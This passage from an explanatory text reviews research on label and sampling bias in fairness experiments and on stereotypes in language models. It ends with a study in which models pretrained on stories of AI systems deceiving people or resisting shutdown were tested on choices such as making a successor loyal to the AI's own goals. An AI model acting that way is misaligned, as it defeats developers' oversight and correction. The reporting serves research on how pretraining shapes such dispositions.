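| Reoffending, African-American defendants (Compas) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Violent crime, non-white communities (Crime) | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Employment, non-white people (Folktables) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Credit risk, people aged 25 or under (German) | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
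| Disease in chest X-rays, women (NIH) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Skin conditions, people with dark skin (Fitzpatrick17k) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Removing every woman from the Adult data raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.21, while relabelling every high-earning woman raised it to 0.55. For the chest X-rays, removing women raised the gap from 0.01 to 0.06, and relabelling raised it to 0.48. In the other six pairings, removing the whole group either made almost no difference or narrowed the gap.

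Small amounts of label bias also did more harm than small amounts of sampling bias. With 80% of the women removed, the gap on the Adult dataset was still only 0.09, so the remaining fifth was enough to train on. Relabelling one in five high-earning women did as much harm as removing all the women. Ceccon and colleagues write that the gap grew with label bias in all their experiments, but their Compas figures don't fit this.

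They conclude that researchers have overemphasised under-representation. This is a fair reading of their results, but they tested only the mildest form of sampling bias, in which people are missing at random and those who remain are still typical of their group. Even with no women in the data, a model can apply what it learned from men to women, though this works less well for faces. They did not test selection that leaves an untypical group, such as records from which mainly the successful women are missing.

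### Why the other features matter

The models were not given anyone's sex, so relabelling women could hurt women more than men only if other features were related to sex. Such features are called proxies for group membership, which is a different sense of "proxy" from the one in which the cost label was a proxy for need. Suppose the invented employer relabels 30 of the 50 qualified women as unqualified. If nothing else in the files is related to sex, the model's score falls from 50% to 35% for everyone, leaving no gap between women and men.

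The results broadly follow this pattern. The four pairings in which the features revealed group membership almost perfectly had the four largest gaps after complete relabelling. In Compas and Folktables, where the proxies were weakest, even complete relabelling made no statistically significant difference. In Folktables the advantaged group's true positive rate fell too, as one would expect if the model could not separate the group with wrong labels from the advantaged group.

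Ceccon and colleagues also removed the features most closely related to group membership, one at a time. As the proxies became weaker, relabelling widened the gap more slowly. Removing features is only a partial repair. The hospital algorithm left out race, but its cost label still disadvantaged Black patients.

### When leaving a group out looks better

Ceccon and colleagues then combined the two kinds of bias. They changed 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels, then compared a model trained on everyone with a model trained without that group. Leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight pairings. For unmarried people in the Adult data, the gap was 0.13 smaller.

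Most of the evidence for this result is weak. The difference was larger than its standard deviation across the repetitions (0.06) only for unmarried people. For women in the same data, the difference was 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The safer conclusion is that adding people with bad labels to the training data may not help them.

Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They suggest that when good data about a disadvantaged group is scarce, developers should use that data to test models before using it for training.

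Adding more data can also mislead the developer. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) compared five strategies for choosing which new cases to collect. Collecting the cases the model is least sure about gave the smallest gap in accuracy between men and women when predictions were checked against the recorded labels, but the largest gap when they were checked against what the labels were supposed to measure.

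### What each kind of damage does to the same applicants

*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) helps explain mathematically why changing labels did so much more harm. It assumes that a biased process produces the available data from a fair world that nobody can observe directly. It considers two such processes, one that relabels people and one that drops them, with probabilities that depend only on a person's group and true label.

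Suppose half of the employer's 100 men and half of its 100 women have strong files, and the rest have weak ones. In each group, 45 of the 50 people with strong files are qualified, as are 5 of the 50 with weak files. Then either the records of 30 of the 50 qualified women go missing, or the employer keeps their records but labels them unqualified. Both faults affect the same share of qualified women with strong files as with weak ones, so 18 of the 45 qualified women with strong files remain correctly recorded.

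If the 30 are missing, 18 of the 23 women with strong files are labelled qualified, or 78%. If the 30 have the wrong label, the figure is 18 out of 50, or 36%. An employer who accepts anyone with a score above 50% would still accept these women in the first case but reject all of them in the second.

In general, dropping people multiplies the odds of a positive label (positives divided by negatives) by a constant for each group. Here the constant is 0.4, because the odds for women with strong files fall from 45:5 to 18:5. Relabelling positives multiplies the probability itself, here also by 0.4, from 90% to 36%. If the files identified qualified women perfectly, dropping 60% of them would leave their score at 100%, while relabelling 60% of them would reduce it to 40%. Good features therefore protect a model much better against dropped people than against wrong labels.

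This difference may also help an analyst tell the two faults apart, which Blum and Stangl pointed out can't be done from the overall proportions. If men and women with the same file really are equally likely to be qualified, the analyst can compare them at several levels of qualification. It suggests missing women if the women's odds are always the same fraction of the men's, and wrong labels if their probabilities are. Favier and colleagues acknowledge that this requires knowing the probabilities accurately, and that real bias may depend on other things in the file.

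### Reweighing by hand

Reweighing, a repair devised by Kamiran and Calders, keeps every record and label but makes some records count for more in training. Each person's weight is

(size of her group × number of people with her label) ÷ (total number of people × number in her group with her label)

Suppose the 30 qualified women are missing. The employer has 50 qualified and 50 unqualified men, and 20 qualified and 50 unqualified women, so 70 of the 170 people are qualified. A qualified woman gets a weight of 70 × 70 ÷ (170 × 20), or 1.44, and an unqualified woman gets 0.82. The 20 qualified women now count as 28.8 of 70 women, or 41%. Qualified men get a weight of 0.82 and unqualified men 1.18, so the weighted share of men who are qualified is also 41%.

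If the 30 women are instead wrongly labeled as unqualified, 70 of the 200 people are recorded as qualified. Each woman recorded as qualified gets a weight of 1.75, which makes the weighted share recorded as qualified 35% in both groups. The 30 wrong labels are still in the data, each with a weight of 0.81.

Reweighing makes the groups equal in both cases but does not restore the original 50%. It preserves the overall share of positives in the biased data, and nothing in that data shows that the share was originally higher. The table shows the percentage recorded as qualified at each stage.

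| | Men, strong files | Women, strong files | Men, weak files | Women, weak files | All men | All women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 30 qualified women missing | 90% | 78% | 10% | 4% | 50% | 29% |
| The same, reweighed | 86% | 86% | 7% | 7% | 41% | 41% |
| 30 qualified women relabelled | 90% | 36% | 10% | 4% | 50% | 20% |
| The same, reweighed | 83% | 55% | 6% | 8% | 35% | 35% |

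When women are missing from the data, reweighing equalizes the average scores of men and women, and also the scores of men and women with the same files. It does so because it multiplies each group's odds by a constant, and dropping people had made the same kind of change. When labels are wrong, reweighing equalizes only the averages. Women with strong files still score far below men with strong files, and an employer filling 50 places by score would give them all to men.

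Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, show that weighting training examples can correct some label bias exactly, without changing any label. They assume that the biased labels are as close to the true ones as possible, given the size of the gap between groups. If that gap is in the share of positive labels, the assumption implies that biased labelling multiplies each group's odds of a positive label by a constant, as dropping people from the data does. This would describe raters who mark women down mostly in doubtful cases, but not raters who reject 60% of women however good their files are.

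### Which repairs worked for which bias

Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, tested eight repairs on the task of predicting which students would pass. They used records of secondary-school students in Portugal and of students on two online courses, one in science and technology and one in social science. They chose these data because male and female students already had similar pass rates, and they made a second version of the school data in which the rates were identical. They treated male students, who did slightly worse, as the disadvantaged group.

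To create label bias, they subtracted a penalty from every male student's mark and added some random noise before applying the pass mark. On a scale from 0 to 20 with a pass mark of 10, a two-point penalty would fail a boy with 11 but not a boy with 15. Ceccon and colleagues had instead chosen at random whose labels to change, regardless of how well a person had done.

They created three kinds of selection bias, their term for what is called sampling bias here:

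- In random selection, male students went missing at random.
- In self-selection, those with low marks were more likely to go missing, as might happen if only the most confident members of a group apply for a job.
- In malicious selection, male students who passed and female students who failed went missing, so the data exaggerated the difference between the groups.

Without any repair, label bias did serious harm. On the social science course it barely changed overall accuracy, but only because fewer than 12% of the students were men; comparisons between the groups revealed the harm. Random selection had almost no effect beyond making the dataset smaller. The other two kinds also had little effect on the online courses, except at extreme levels, as long as the features predicted the results well. When the researchers kept only nine background facts, such as age band and previous education,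 and removed measures such as how often a student logged in, both kinds made the models less fair, as one would expect from the employer's example.

The table summarises how the repairs performed against the three harmful kinds of bias, judged on undamaged data.

| Repair | Label bias | Self-selection | Malicious selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Mostly helped, but could reduce accuracy when bias was strong | Worked well | Worked well |
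| Massaging: change training labels near the borderline until pass rates match | Narrowed gaps, with mixed effects on accuracy | Made female students the disadvantaged group | Often overcorrected |
| Unawareness: remove sex from the features | Usually worked well | Worked well | Worked well |
| Change the least certain predictions until pass rates match | Best method at moderate and high levels | Did harm | Overcorrected |
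| Change the least certain predictions until error rates match (two versions) | Mostly narrowed gaps, with mixed effects otherwise | Greatly widened gaps | Varied between datasets |
| Equalised odds post-processing: change some predictions at random | Unreliable, and often less accurate | Mixed | Mixed |
| Calibrated equalised odds: replace some people's scores with their group's average | No help, or harm | Never helped | Did increasing harm |

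Massaging and reweighing come from the same paper by Kamiran and Calders, but they suit different problems. If massaging changed equal numbers of men's and women's labels in the employer's mislabelled records, it would mark 15 more women as qualified and 15 men as unqualified, choosing the women with the best files and the men with the worst. Among people with strong files, 66% of women and 70% of men would then be labelled qualified, a much smaller gap than reweighing's 55% and 83%. However, about 13 of the 15 women and all 15 men really are qualified, so massaging would narrow the gap by adding mistakes, raising the number of wrong labels from 30 to about 35.

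In the records with missing women, every label is correct. Massaging would make the overall shares equal by changing the labels of about nine women and nine men, which would introduce about 18 errors.

Self-selection creates a worse problem for such methods because it makes the disadvantaged group look better than it is. In the earlier example, the women approved by the strict loan officer repaid more often than the men for the same reason. Massaging, as Legast and colleagues applied it, and the methods that change uncertain predictions only move decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group, but after self-selection the correction needs to go the other way.

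Unawareness did surprisingly well, since other research has often found it inadequate. In these data sex had little to do with passing, and once it was removed, the other features apparently did little to make the models treat men and women differently. Ceccon and colleagues removed group membership in every experiment, but label bias still produced gaps of up to 0.67 where the proxies were strong. Unawareness would probably work less well for an employer whose files contain names or women's clubs than it did for Legast and colleagues.

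Reweighing has done better against label bias in other comparisons. *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023) added Blum and Stangl's two kinds of bias to training data and found that reweighing kept both accuracy and fairness stable under each. The two studies used different datasets and changed labels in different ways, so their results don't necessarily conflict. In the employer's example, too, reweighing raises women with strong files from 36% to 55%, so an employer who accepts everyone above 50% would accept them.

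### How bias in the test data distorts the results

Most developers have no undamaged records to test on. Suppose a perfect model accepts exactly the 50 qualified men and 50 qualified women, and an auditor checks it against each set of damaged records.

After 30 qualified women are relabelled as unqualified, the auditor still sees that the model accepts 50% of men and 50% of women, but 30 of the accepted women now count as mistakes. Measured accuracy drops to 85%, and the measured false positive rate is 37.5% for women and zero for men. A model that perfectly reproduced the employer's prejudice would have a measured accuracy of 100% and equal error rates for men and women.

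With 30 qualified women missing from the test, every verdict the auditor checks is correct. But the auditor finds that the model accepts 50% of men and only 29% of women, because the women in the test are no longer typical. To make these rates match, a developer would have to accept unqualified women or reject qualified men.

Legast and colleagues found the same pattern across five measures. Label bias distorted the three that use the recorded label: accuracy, the difference in error rates, and an index of how unequally the model spreads benefits. It did not affect the difference in pass rates or a measure of whether similar people get the same prediction, because both depend only on the model's output. Selection bias distorted all five because it changes which people an auditor calculates them on. Its distortions were generally smaller than the largest ones from label bias.

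A measure that uses the recorded label can occasionally remain accurate despite label bias. In the relabelled example, the perfect model's true positive rate is still 100% for both groups. More generally, *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) proves that if a past decision-maker wrongly rejected qualified members of the disadvantaged group at a constant rate, cut-offs that equalise true positive rates in the biased data also equalise the real ones. The same is not true of false positive rates. The result depends on the errors being unrelated to how qualified people are. If borderline qualified candidates are wrongly rejected more often, as with a penalty on marks, those who remain labelled positive are unusually strong, and the measured true positive rate is misleading.

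The distortion can even make a worsening model appear to improve. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) deliberately corrupted the outlines used to train a model to trace objects in pictures. On one set of face photographs, raising the corruption from 50% to 75% reduced the measured gap between groups from 11.4% to 10.0%. Measured against the correct outlines, the gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%.

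Ceccon and colleagues propose a warning sign of label bias that needs no correct labels. They measure how much better a model separates recorded positives from recorded negatives in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged one. When they added label bias to the data, this gap grew in nearly every dataset. But the gap could also be large because the features are less informative about one group, as Chen and colleagues found for some patients, so it cannot replace a second measurement of the true target. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may be unable to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that differ.

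### Fairness and accuracy

In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan challenged the widespread belief that making a model fairer must make it less accurate. They added increasing amounts of label or selection bias to simulated data. They found the usual conflict between fairness and accuracy on the biased test data, but the two tended to improve together on the unbiased data.

*ABCFair* (2024) reports a similar result for school records with both biased and unbiased labels. Methods that seemed to offer the best compromise between accuracy and fairness on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. Several of the repairs Legast and colleagues tested also improved both accuracy and fairness.

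Accuracy and fairness can still conflict. In these experiments the correct answers were fair by the researchers' own standard, so moving towards them had to improve both. But if two groups really differ in how often they repay loans, approving them at equal rates can make a lender's decisions less accurate.

Favier and colleagues used their theory to explain Wick and colleagues' results, but it does not account for everything. They say that reweighing moves away from the fair answer under selection bias, but also that it was the method that addressed selection bias. Both descriptions are partly true in the employer's example, because reweighing makes the groups equal but at 41% instead of 50%. In their own simulation, reweighing did worse against selection bias than they had predicted. They suspected that random forests, the type of model they used, respond weakly to weights, but reweighing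 worked well for Legast and colleagues, who also used random forests.

### How far the results reach

The bias in all these experiments is artificial. Prejudiced raters do not pick 20% of qualified women at random, and a fixed penalty on marks is only slightly more realistic. A NeurIPS referee objected that *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) had no results from real datasets. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) found that enforcing equal rates while ignoring bad labels can do harm, but it lists its reliance on artificial corruption as a limitation. Real data may also have several faults at once, whereas Legast and colleagues added only one at a time.

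These experiments only assume that the original data are fair. Ceccon and colleagues' "unbiased" test sets are random samples of the original datasets, and gaps of 0.36 for unmarried people and 0.33 for non-white communities existed before they changed anything. Legast and colleagues note that other researchers have seriously criticised Adult, Compas and the German credit data, all of which Ceccon and colleagues use. If the original labels already disadvantage a group, the experiment measures the effect of adding more label bias. Legast and colleagues chose data with similar pass rates to reduce this problem, but similar rates do not prove that each student got the mark they deserved.

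Both studies used fairly small and simple models for tabular data, and the second looked only at students. Neither tested a language model.

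## Stereotypes that language models take from human writing

Language models learn stereotypes from the words that writers tend to use together. Their training data is running text, whereas the experiments that relabelled or removed people used tables of facts about them.

### From word counts to a résumé

Suppose a corpus contains 5,000 passages that give a female accountant's age and 5,000 that give a male accountant's age. Suppose also that the accountant is under 40 in 60% of the passages about women and 40% of the passages about men, although female and male accountants actually have the same age distribution, with half of each group under 40.

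As with the pronouns for engineers, pretraining teaches the model the proportions in the text rather than the true ones. After "Maria, an accountant, is aged", it will give ages under 40 a total probability of about 60%. Repeating the stereotype therefore serves the model's training objective.

A user then asks the model to write a résumé for Maria, with a date of birth. The model produces the date token by token from the same kind of probabilities. If the accountants under 40 average 35 years and the rest average 50, the Marias will average 41 over many requests and the Michaels 44. If the user also asks for a score out of 100, the model predicts which number would follow such a résumé. Writers tend to praise long experience, so the Marias, who are younger on average, will probably score lower, even without any instruction about women.

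A language model can apply a stereotype to a name and a job that never appear together in its training text. Like a word embedding, the model gives similar lists of numbers to words that people use in similar contexts, so a pattern in passages about accountants also affects what it predicts about a bookkeeper.

### Word associations and real occupations

Researchers first measured such associations systematically in word embeddings. In their 2016 draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan used GloVe, an embedding trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. The final version, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017), appeared in *Science*.

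The draft measures how strongly a word w is associated with one set of words, A, rather than another, B:

association = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

The cosine, cos, is 1 when two words' lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If "nurse" had an average cosine of 0.45 with female words and 0.30 with male words, its association with women would be 0.15.

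The researchers took their word lists from the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words into paired categories. People are faster when a pairing matches an association they already hold, such as flowers with pleasant words. The embedding's effect size, which cannot exceed 2, is the difference in average association between two sets of words, divided by the standard deviation across all those words.

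| Association | Effect size in people | Effect size in the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant ones | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant ones | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Men's names with careers, women's names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male words with science, female words with the arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

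The columns have different scales because one reflects variation in people's reaction times and the other variation among words. The table therefore shows that the associations run in the same direction, but it doesn't show that the embedding is more prejudiced about careers than people are.

Some associations reflected facts about the world. Across 50 occupations, the strength of the association between an occupation's name and women correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that job, according to American labour statistics for 2015. For first names that both sexes use, the association with women correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of people with the name who are women.

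A high correlation means that the embedding ranked the occupations in roughly the right order, but not that the text had the right proportions. If writers mentioned women at a third of their true rate in every occupation, the correlation between mentions and true shares would be perfect, even though the corpus would show 5% women among engineers instead of 15%.

In a blog post about the draft, Bryson (2016) connects the results to the theory that a word's meaning is just how people use it. On that view, a program that learns what words mean will also learn the prejudices in their use. According to the draft, a prejudice differs from other regularities only in its harmful consequences. The training procedure has no information about consequences, so it learns to associate nurses with women in the same way that it learns to associate insects with unpleasantness.

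### Women who are younger online than at work

Researchers need a fact, such as people's actual ages, to check whether a stereotype distorts reality. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) compares how old women and men appear online with how old they are in the American workforce.

The census showed no systematic age difference between working women and men, and occupations with more women did not have younger workers. In 2023, the correlation between an occupation's share of women and the median age of its workers was −0.05 across 594 occupations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

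A study of nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube found that women appeared younger than men. People or software had to estimate age from many of the faces, which could introduce bias, but the celebrities' dates of birth were known. Female celebrities were on average 6.5 years younger than male ones on IMDb, 5.4 years younger in Google's images and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. Some of these pictures may accurately reflect an industry that prefers young actresses.

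Pictures of ordinary occupations are therefore a better test. The researchers matched 867 categories of people in Google Images to census occupations. The census publishes ages by sex only for five broad industries, so they compared average ages at that level. In sales, services, and production and transport, working women were older than working men in every year they examined, from 2019 to 2023, but the men in Google's pictures were older than the women. The researchers weighted every occupation in an industry equally, whereas the census figures give more weight to occupations with more workers, so the mix of jobs could explain part of the mismatch.

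The age gap was larger for occupations with higher status and pay, though only slightly, with correlations of about 0.1.

Guilbeault and colleagues also tested nine language models, several of them word embeddings. For GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, they used two scales, one from female to male and one from young to old. They wrote 50 sentences for each end of each scale and measured where 3,495 categories of people fell on both. "Intern" and "secretary" were near the young, female end, and "chairman of the board" was near the old, male end. The correlation between the two scales was 0.87, and the other eight models showed the same pattern. The correlation may be that high partly because the scales overlap inside the model, although the result held with other sentences. It also can't be compared directly with the census because it isn't measured in years.

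### ChatGPT's invented applicants

In June 2024 the researchers asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, to write résumés for 54 occupations. They used 16 women's names and 16 men's names, chosen to be similar in popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest, and made each request 20 times, which produced 34,560 résumés. On average, applicants with women's names were 1.6 years younger than those with men's names, had graduated 1.3 years later and had 0.9 years less experience. When the prompt gave no name or sex, the applicants' average age fell between those of the two groups.

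The researchers then had ChatGPT score each résumé from 1 to 100. Scores rose with the applicant's age and rose faster for men, so older men got the highest scores. Men gained an extra 0.04 points per year of age, or about 1.2 points over 30 years. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* summarises this as ChatGPT ranking women as less qualified, but also notes that young women scored higher than young men.

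The gap in ages is stronger evidence of a stereotype than the gap in scores. ChatGPT invented everything in the résumés, so the older men's may have scored higher because they described better careers. The researchers controlled for occupation and name but not for the rest of the content. A study of real recruitment would give the same résumé to applicants with different names, as audits of language models used as recruiters do.

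The experiment also can't show where ChatGPT's stereotype came from, because OpenAI's post-training could have added, enlarged or reduced the age gap. In Stanford's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*, Guilbeault says the cause is probably complex, and according to the article, companies keep their training methods secret. GPT-2 Large is better evidence for pretraining-text bias because it is a base model, but the researchers measured its associations and did not have it write résumés. Both results are consistent with pretraining-text bias, but they don't establish that one caused the other.

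### Judging people by their dialect

Researchers can also find stereotypes by using dialect, which can suggest a writer's race without naming it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a linguistics method in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standard American English. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up".

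The researchers put each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of various adjectives as the next word. For each adjective, they took the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities after the two versions of the tweet. If "lazy" had a probability of 0.4% after the African American version and 0.2% after the standard one, the ratio would be 2 and its logarithm 0.69. A positive average over many tweets means the model associates "lazy" with the dialect. Since the two versions of each tweet mean the same thing, their content can't explain the difference.

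Researchers tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The adjectives that the models associated with African American English were more negative than any that Americans had chosen for African Americans in surveys going back to 1933. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs.

In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models preferred conviction for 68.7% of the texts in African American English and 62.1% of those in standard English. When the researchers specified that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models preferred the death penalty for 27.7% of the African American English texts and 22.8% of the standard English ones. These rates include a second collection of tweets whose meanings were not matched across the two dialects, so content may explain part of the differences. The researchers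 report that the two collections gave broadly consistent results.

Tests with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text indicated that a general tendency to give low ratings to unfamiliar or incorrect English could not adequately explain the models' results.

When the researchers named African Americans instead of using the dialect, the models' adjectives were much more favourable. Post-training may have widened this difference. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. For speakers of the dialect, it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03. The two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of human feedback.

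The prejudice against speakers of African American English was already present in GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, which were not trained on human feedback. Hofmann and colleagues attribute it to the pretraining text, which includes parodies of the dialect, but they did not test this explanation by altering the text.

### Newer models and other dialects

The same prejudice appears in later models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three post-trained models (LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4) rate each tweet in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The standard version's average advantage was between 0.59 and 0.69 standard deviations of the within-pair differences for articulateness, and below 0.2 for determination.

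The gaps mostly grew when the models rated both versions together, as they might when ranking applicants. In DeepSeek-V3, the average effect increased by 52%. Tests that present one text at a time may therefore underestimate the bias when models compare texts.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect did not remove the bias and often increased it. They present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, but the two studies asked different questions. Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans without showing any text, while Kondapally and colleagues added a label to a tweet that the model could still read. When models rated tweets one at a time, the label reduced the bias in LLaMA and DeepSeek. *Aligning to What?* (2025), a study of alignment training, conflicts more clearly with Hofmann and colleagues, because every model in it described African Americans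 unfavourably even when the prompt named their race. The favourable descriptions that Hofmann and colleagues reported in 2024 may therefore not be typical of language models.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, extended the method to Nigerian English. They put 260 statements, each in four varieties of English, into prompts about choosing a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate. In all ten openly available models they tested, African American English and Nigerian Pidgin raised the probability of negative adjectives compared with standard American English. Some were base models, so the effect does not require post-training.

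The study's design also helps separate the effects of race and prestige. Nigerian Standard English has the same national and racial associations as Pidgin, but Nigerians use it in schools and offices. The models favoured it over standard American English for tenants but penalised it in the more personal settings. Neither race nor prestige alone explains this pattern. One weakness is that a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers checked them.

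### Is a corpus just another sample?

One could argue that these stereotypes are a form of sampling bias, because a corpus contains only some of what people could have written about the world. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues acknowledge that their web text did not represent any one population and may have been disproportionately American. Guilbeault and colleagues cite evidence that men are over-represented among Reddit users and Wikipedia editors, whose writing companies often use for training. Older working women may be missing from the text just as darker-skinned women were missing from collections of faces.

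The objection is partly right, but it combines two kinds of omission. A corpus can leave out some writers, or it can accurately record what people wrote and still misrepresent the world because of what they chose to write about. The second is usually called reporting bias, a mismatch between how often something occurs and how often people mention it. Writers mention what is notable and omit what readers will assume. They seldom write that a banana is yellow, but they may well mention a green one. The mismatch can go in either direction. Writers may specify that an engineer is a woman because they find that unusual, or they may leave women engineers out because they picture engineers as men.

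In the earlier example, women were 15% of engineers but 5% of the engineers in the corpus. Suppose men wrote 80% of the passages about engineers, and 4% of the engineers they described were women. Women wrote the other 20%, and 9% of the engineers they described were women. Together that gives 3.2% + 1.8% = 5%. If a developer balances the corpus so that women write half of these passages, the figure rises to 6.5%, and even if women wrote all of them it would reach only 9%. The shortage of women writers therefore explains a small part of the gap, and the rest comes from what both groups choose to write about.

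One could call reporting bias a form of sampling bias, with engineers as the population and mentions of engineers as the sample. This works fairly well for facts such as age and sex, because the mentions can be compared with the real workforce. It works less well for the dialect results. A writer who calls a speaker of African American English lazy is making a judgement, not reporting an observation from a population of lazy and hard-working people. If the judgement is unfair, it resembles a prejudiced rater's label more than a sampling error.

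There is also some evidence that too little text in a dialect is not the main cause of the prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models predicted African American English more accurately than smaller ones but associated it with worse traits. Abdullah and Orji cite a similar comparison in which GPT-4 understood minority varieties of English better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its replies showed more stereotyping. If a shortage of text were the main cause, prejudice should have fallen as understanding improved. The evidence is indirect because neither comparison varied only the amount of dialect text.

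Correcting the sample would not remove every association. A corpus that reported the true shares of women in nursing and engineering would still link each job to one sex.

Guilbeault and colleagues suggest that training on text from equal numbers of women and men might reduce the age stereotype. The effect would depend on how differently women and men write about age, which the study did not measure. Researchers can test such remedies directly by altering the pretraining corpus.

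## Experiments that change what a language model reads or is taught later

As with the ages in ChatGPT's résumés, researchers cannot tell from a finished assistant's answers whether a bias came from pretraining or post-training. Testing a base model rules out post-training but does not identify which text caused the bias. A corpus may link secretaries with women through pronouns, first names, job advertisements and film plots, and a researcher who counts only one of these may attribute to it an effect caused by another.

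Outsiders often know too little about the corpus to count anything in it. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 open language model releases against a list of disclosure criteria. Only two met the criterion for describing the mix of languages in the pretraining text, and only three met the criterion for describing the mix of subject areas.

An experimenter can avoid both problems by training two models in the same way on texts that differ in one respect. If the models then behave differently, by more than training runs differ by chance, the change in the text was a cause. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) describe a version that needs less computation because it doesn't require pretraining from scratch. They go back to a saved copy of a model partway through pretraining, alter selected documents in the next batch of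 text and repeat that part of the training. They point out that a cause in this sense may not be the only one, and that removing it may not make the behaviour disappear.

### Swapping pronouns

Some of the earliest interventions dealt with gender. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a set of open models for research, swapped gendered pronouns in the pretraining text. The retrained models showed less bias on a test of which pronoun a model links to an occupation, and their general reading ability did not fall much. Nadkarni and colleagues swapped pronouns only in documents that mentioned the occupations in their test, and found that those documents did not fully explain the model's bias. Some of that bias may come from text the swap left unchanged, such as names or passages about related jobs.

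*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used very small models, which need little enough computing power to pretrain several times. The researchers added a gender-reversed copy of every sentence with a gendered word, such as "he is a nurse" for "she is a nurse", which made the corpus about 59% larger. Bias had grown steadily during training on the original corpus. The balanced corpus prevented that growth, and repeating the experiment with different random seeds (the starting numbers for the random choices in training) gave much the same result.

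The added sentences balanced the genders, but they also gave the model more text and more repetition. The researchers therefore trained another model on a corpus with the same number of extra sentences, all exact duplicates of randomly chosen ones. This reduced bias only slightly, so most of the improvement came from the balance between genders.

### Stories about how AI systems behave

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on a different disposition. They tested whether a model that reads about AI systems deceiving people or resisting shutdown becomes more inclined to do the same. They call such behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what the system's developers intend.

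The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on about 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on the unfiltered text. For another, they used a list of terms to filter out documents about AI, which removed 9.3% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining, and replaced them with repeats of the remaining documents. Two more models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents written by other language models, which made up about 1% of the total. In one set of synthetic documents, AI systems took the misaligned action, and in the other they considered it but chose the aligned one. The documents imitated formats such as research papers, news articles, lectures and science fiction.

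The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to its own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any post-training.

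| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Left in | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Left in, with misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Left in, with aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The held-out questions are the better test of a general disposition. Each matched question had thousands of documents, so a model could do well on it by learning which option AI systems choose in that particular situation. On the held-out questions, the aligned examples cut misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, while the misaligned examples made no difference.

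The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model whose choices didn't depend on their content would choose the misaligned option half the time. The results, 45% and 51%, are both close to that. They could mean that the models had learned little about what an AI assistant would do, or that strong tendencies in opposite directions on different questions cancelled out. Text about well-behaved AI systems clearly had an effect, the third and largest in the table, but the figures are weak evidence that ordinary text makes a model favour misbehaviour.

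The filter also removed far more than stories about dangerous AI, because it targeted general discussion of AI as well. The drop from 45% to 31% therefore shows that this text mattered, but not that its gloomy parts were responsible. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, because each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip. Chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain a fall from 45% to 9%, but they might explain a rise from 45% to 51%.

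### What remained after post-training

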